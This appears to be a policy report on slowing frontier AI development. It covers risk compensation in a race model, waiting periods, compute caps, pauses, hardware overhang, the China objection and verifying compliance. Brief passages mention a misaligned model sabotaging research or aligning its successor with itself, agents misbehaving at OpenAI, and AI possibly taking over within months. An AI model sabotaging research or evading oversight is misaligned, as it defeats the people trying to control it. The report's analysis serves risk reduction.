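In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3, one state starts at level 2 and its rival starts at level 1. Each attempt to use the weaker, better-understood version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues vary the risk of using the most powerful version and find that the states change their behaviour at about 17 and 20 percent. The last column of the table follows from their formulas and the other values they chose.

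| Risk at each use of the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version only if the laggard catches up | about 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version, the laggard waits, and both use the most powerful version if the laggard catches up | about 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version they have | about 17% |
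| 6% | Both always use the most powerful version they have | about 6% |

If safety researchers cut the risk of using a powerful technology from 22 to 16 percent, they would quadruple the overall risk. Two states that are too frightened to use their most powerful technology at 22 percent would no longer be at 16 percent, and each would also have to worry that the other will use it first. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they have better brakes. Even a cut to 6 percent would leave the world in slightly more danger than at 22 percent.

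The table assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous of the stable patterns of behaviour, so real rivals could behave more dangerously. The exact thresholds depend on invented numbers and don't apply to AI. Only the overall pattern is useful, and it also appears with more than two competitors and when no level of knowledge is completely safe.

In this model, better safety methods lower the total risk once competitors are already using their most powerful technology at every stage, because they can't become any more reckless in response. Improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals take the risk anyway. Friendlier rivals might have held back without the improvement, so it has to be large to lower the total risk. Reducing enmity never increases the risk, and often lowers it.

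*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that a careful company's large lead over a capable and desperate rival may be worse than a close race. When hostility is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning with inferior technology, it gambles, so the race becomes safer if it catches up. If rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

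An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), found something similar. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, which suggests that rivals far behind a leader are less likely to follow its example on safety. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This gives some hope for the race to the top, since one side's restraint may encourage the other's. Companies with billions of dollars at stake may behave differently from people playing a game.

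AI companies don't fit either model neatly. They release new systems every few months, and most releases end in neither victory nor disaster. They also don't know the risk they are taking, whereas the states in the model know it exactly. Even so, frontier companies are already training and using their most powerful systems, and this is the situation in which better safety methods help. Risk compensation is a greater danger for steps they have so far been reluctant to take, such as letting AI run its own research with little supervision. A safety method that made this step somewhat less dangerous could lead them to take it years earlier.

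Companies can use a safety gain to develop AI faster only if they are free to choose their pace. If a binding rule already limited that pace or how much autonomy they could give their models, a better safety method would lower the risk without companies offsetting the benefit.

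## What slowing down would buy, and what happens to hardware meanwhile

A binding limit on the pace of AI could cover the models companies use for research, the compute they use for training, or all work on more capable systems. The choice affects how much time a slowdown gains and what builds up while it lasts.

### What each kind of slowdown restrains

| Form | What it restrains | What can continue |
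|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Using a new model to help build the next one | Training, sales, and research with older models |
| Limit on training compute | The size of each training run | Better methods, and longer computation when a model answers |
| Cap on compute for capability research | Experiments, training runs and the AI agents that help with them | Sales and safety research |
| General pause | All work on more capable leading models | Use of existing models, and chip production unless the pause covers it |

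Better methods gradually weaken a limit on training compute, just as they weaken a compute threshold. If training runs stayed the same size, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 15-fold, which is about 40 percent of its former pace on a logarithmic scale.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), presents a series of options and suggests a temporary pause as the simplest. The US government could enforce a pause by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could later resume training under minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability work. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that they gained little by hiding capability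 work in it.

Ideally, Lifland and colleagues would limit risk itself, for instance to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

which is hardly strict. They also acknowledge that such risk estimates are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could apply the rule badly.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

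Amodei wants to prevent AI models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding. In November 2026, he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen it. As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

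The restriction covers only capability research, so safety researchers can use a new model from the first day. Capability research also carries on, but with the previous model. It loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided:

delay per generation = wait × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

The formula holds as long as each generation takes longer to develop than the wait. A 60-day wait delays research by 30 days if the new model would double the speed of research, and by 12 days if it would make research only 25 percent faster. These delays add up over successive generations.

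Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total effect with the AI Futures Project's own, more detailed model. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, by 126 days. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland reports estimates for two earlier milestones:

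| Wait | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. They assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company might make several small improvements without triggering a wait.

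The results also depend on how fast AI would progress without a slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of their model in which AI improves more slowly at judging which experimental results will have real value. The variant predicts AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the AI Futures Project's assumption. Changing that one assumption moves the date by 20 months, about five times the delay from a 60-day wait.

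A 60-day wait by itself would therefore gain about a third of a year, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting gains 2.6 days with the shorter wait and 2.1 with the longer one. At the lower rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of almost six months, and probably more, since the gain per day was lower for the longer wait. Amodei's plan also contains other measures, including government power to block training.

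Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day commitment absurdly small. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay over six generations of models would be only 6 × 14 = 84 days. If research continued at half speed, it would be 42 days. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do.

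Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei calls this a substantial sacrifice because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Both views can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead while its own research and everyone else's continue almost as before.

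The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when a company releases the model to the public, as AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Patel considers public release less dangerous than using a model to build its successor, so he thinks a company that isn't confident enough to release a model shouldn't use it to build the next one. His rule would give outsiders time to find a model's flaws before the company used it to build another. It would also encourage companies to release powerful models sooner, which is a drawback if criminals can get around the safeguards.

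### Moving compute to customers

A cap on compute for capability research could gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent for customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI's abilities driven by AI research, by a year. That is about three times the delay Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use it to set up a more lasting policy.

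The delay depends on how companies use their chips now. In the example, the cap would cut the compute used for capability research to 23 percent of its former level. At a company that had been using half its compute for such research, the cut would be only to 30 percent.

A cap on AI R&D compute works immediately, whereas a waiting period has more effect as models become more useful to researchers. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. They say a long wait also delays the point at which a misaligned model is capable enough to sabotage research or align its successor with itself. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining the two policies, but recommends pursuing just one if only that one is politically feasible.

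### Hardware overhang

Chipmakers would keep delivering chips while AI developers held back. Computing power that builds up unused during a pause is called a hardware overhang, and it allows a sudden jump in AI capability afterwards. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI cited this as a reason to prefer that advanced AI arrive sooner, because its abilities would then probably rise more gradually. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) supports controlling the pace of AI but calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. An overhang is one way that position could be worse.

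If the world's stock of AI compute triples during a one-year pause, a developer with the same share of the world's chips can start a training run three times as large as its last one as soon as the pause ends. Without the pause, the largest run would have grown fivefold, so the developer makes up only part of the missed growth.

Training does not use up chips, so a pause does not leave the world with more chips than it would otherwise have had. By itself, a pause can cause a sudden return towards the old trend, but not a jump beyond it. That would happen only if a developer devoted a much larger share of its chips to a single run than it would have without the pause, or if chipmakers produced more chips because of the pause.

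Improvements in methods can build up too. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, and the first run after a pause uses *x* times as much of it as the last run before the pause, then

months of normal progress = 12 × ln(x) / ln(15)

The table applies this to several versions of the one-year pause. In two of them, chip orders fall and the stock grows by only half.

| During the pause | Effective compute of the next run | Normal progress made in one step | Delay that remains |
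|---|---|---|---|
| Chips triple, research on methods stops | 3 times | 5 months | 7 months |
| Chips triple, research on methods continues | 9 times | 10 months | 2 months |
| The same, and the developer doubles its share of chips | 18 times | 13 months | none, 1 month ahead of trend |
| Chips grow by half, research on methods stops | 1.5 times | 2 months | 10 months |
| Chips grow by half, research on methods continues | 4.5 times | 7 months | 5 months |

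A ban that covered only large training runs could therefore lose most of its effect once it ended. If chips and methods both kept improving, ten months of progress would arrive in a single model, and safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study. The table probably overstates the problem, because researchers would find it harder to improve methods without large runs to test them on.

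Even then, the pause would delay dangers that were close. An ability that would have appeared six months into the one-year pause couldn't appear until the pause was over. One two years away would arrive only about two months late. A pause followed by rapid catching up is therefore more useful for finishing a safeguard that is nearly ready than for solving a problem that needs many more years.

It is unclear whether a pause would reduce chip orders. Companies also buy chips to run existing models, and strong demand for those models could keep orders high. But investors are partly paying for models that don't exist yet, and their confidence has already weakened. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes a November stock market crash, which wiped out about $3 trillion, to doubts that AI revenue can justify the spending. It cites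 an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A long pause could deepen those doubts. A one-year pause would have less effect on the supply of computing power, because large data centres take about two years to build and many of those due to open would already be under construction.

Halting new data centre construction would not immediately stop growth in effective compute either. Companies cancelled at least 21 large American data centre projects between July and early November, according to *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. In the article's extreme case, companies finish the American sites already under construction but build no others, and capacity levels off around 2028 at 2 to 2.5 times its present level. Effective compute would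 still grow about sixfold a year, because chips would do twice as much work per watt each year and methods would improve threefold. The assumption about chips looks optimistic. Their energy efficiency has recently improved by 40 percent a year, and at that rate effective compute would grow about fourfold a year.

Caps on research compute leave an overhang as well. A company that has moved chips to customers can move them back. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example tripled its chips during a year under the 15 percent cap, lifting the cap would allow it to multiply its compute for capability research by

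3 × 64 / 15 ≈ 13

almost overnight. Without the cap, the increase would have been threefold and spread over the year. Regulators could prevent the jump by raising the cap in steps.

Waiting periods create less of this problem if training can continue. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes letting developers keep training a model while its earlier versions wait. Blocking training, annawang argues, would lead to an "algorithmic overhang" as methods improved in the meantime. It would also give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

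### The China objection

A slowdown in one country could hand the lead to another. On 29 October 2026, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American lead over China at a few months in AI research, but at about 9 to 1 in AI compute. The research lead changes as follows:

new US lead = old lead − US delay + Chinese delay

If the US leads China by four months and pauses for a year while China doesn't slow down, China ends up eight months ahead. But Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models and may steal methods or the models themselves, so Lifland and colleagues expect a US slowdown to slow China too. If the year-long pause delays China by six months, China ends up two months ahead. A 60-day waiting period that delays the US by four months and China by two would leave the US two months ahead.

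Parrack thinks America's compute advantage would let it slow down modestly without falling behind China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those figures, it could match the Chinese company's pace with about 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many of them. Parrack adds that better security would protect a lead that China could otherwise erase by stealing a model.

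Racing also causes setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and that the company has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these problems, but we can't conclude from one company's experience that the whole country would progress as fast if it slowed down.

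The compute advantage has limits. Parrack considers whether China might pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, and whether US export controls might fail. More chips also wouldn't speed up research that American companies had stopped, so the argument supports a controlled pace much better than a general pause.

Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first or people to lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants the US to keep its export controls while it seeks an agreement with China.

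The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause immediately and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland argues that the pause would gain time and show China that the US is serious. If China seemed determined to race whatever the US did, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Lifland expects the safety work to take many years, which is far longer than any American lead.

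Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Even Amodei's goal of a year or two is longer than a lead of a few months. The US could gain that much time without falling behind only if its slowdown delayed China almost as much, its extra chips made up the difference, or the two countries reached an agreement. International coordination therefore matters more to Amodei's plan than his emphasis on American legislation suggests.

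It is uncertain whether the US and China will agree to slow AI development. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), josefely argues that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work and that the two countries need ways to check on each other. The post also cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, so a slowdown might be popular in the US. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

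### Checking that companies and countries comply

To enforce a cap on research compute, inspectors would need to know what a company's chips are being used for. In a longer version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this could work. Each company would log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. AI systems and staff would classify the jobs as capability work or something else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

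A company could cheat by renting chips elsewhere and not reporting them, or by labelling capability research as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to deceive them. If that means 6 percent of all its compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent.

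They also suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 supposedly harmless projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a share *f* of that compute really went to capability research, the chance that the sample would include at least one such project is

1 − (1 − f)³⁰

or 96 percent if *f* is 10 percent, but only 45 percent if it is 2 percent. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description. Random checks are therefore better at exposing large violations than small ones.

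Auditors could use similar logs to enforce a waiting period, by checking which models a company used for research. Under annawang's proposal, the wait would begin when the company gave the auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a model's exact numbers. Changing the model would change the hash, so the company couldn't secretly substitute a newer version. The auditor would still need the logs to detect any use of unregistered models.

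Countries could start by checking each other's hardware. Governments can watch large data centres from space, and because few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they find. But satellite images and sales records show only that computing power exists, not whether it is serving customers or training a new model. To learn how it is being used, each country would have to let inspectors see logs from inside its data centres, which could reveal secrets that help a rival.

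If inspectors couldn't account for 5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missing million could complete a training run twice the size of Grok 4's in about a month. The hidden chips would also become more useful if training methods kept improving threefold a year, because a run that needs a million chips today would need about 37,000 in three years. A long-lasting agreement would therefore require detecting ever smaller clusters or restricting research on training methods, which is much harder to see than a data centre.
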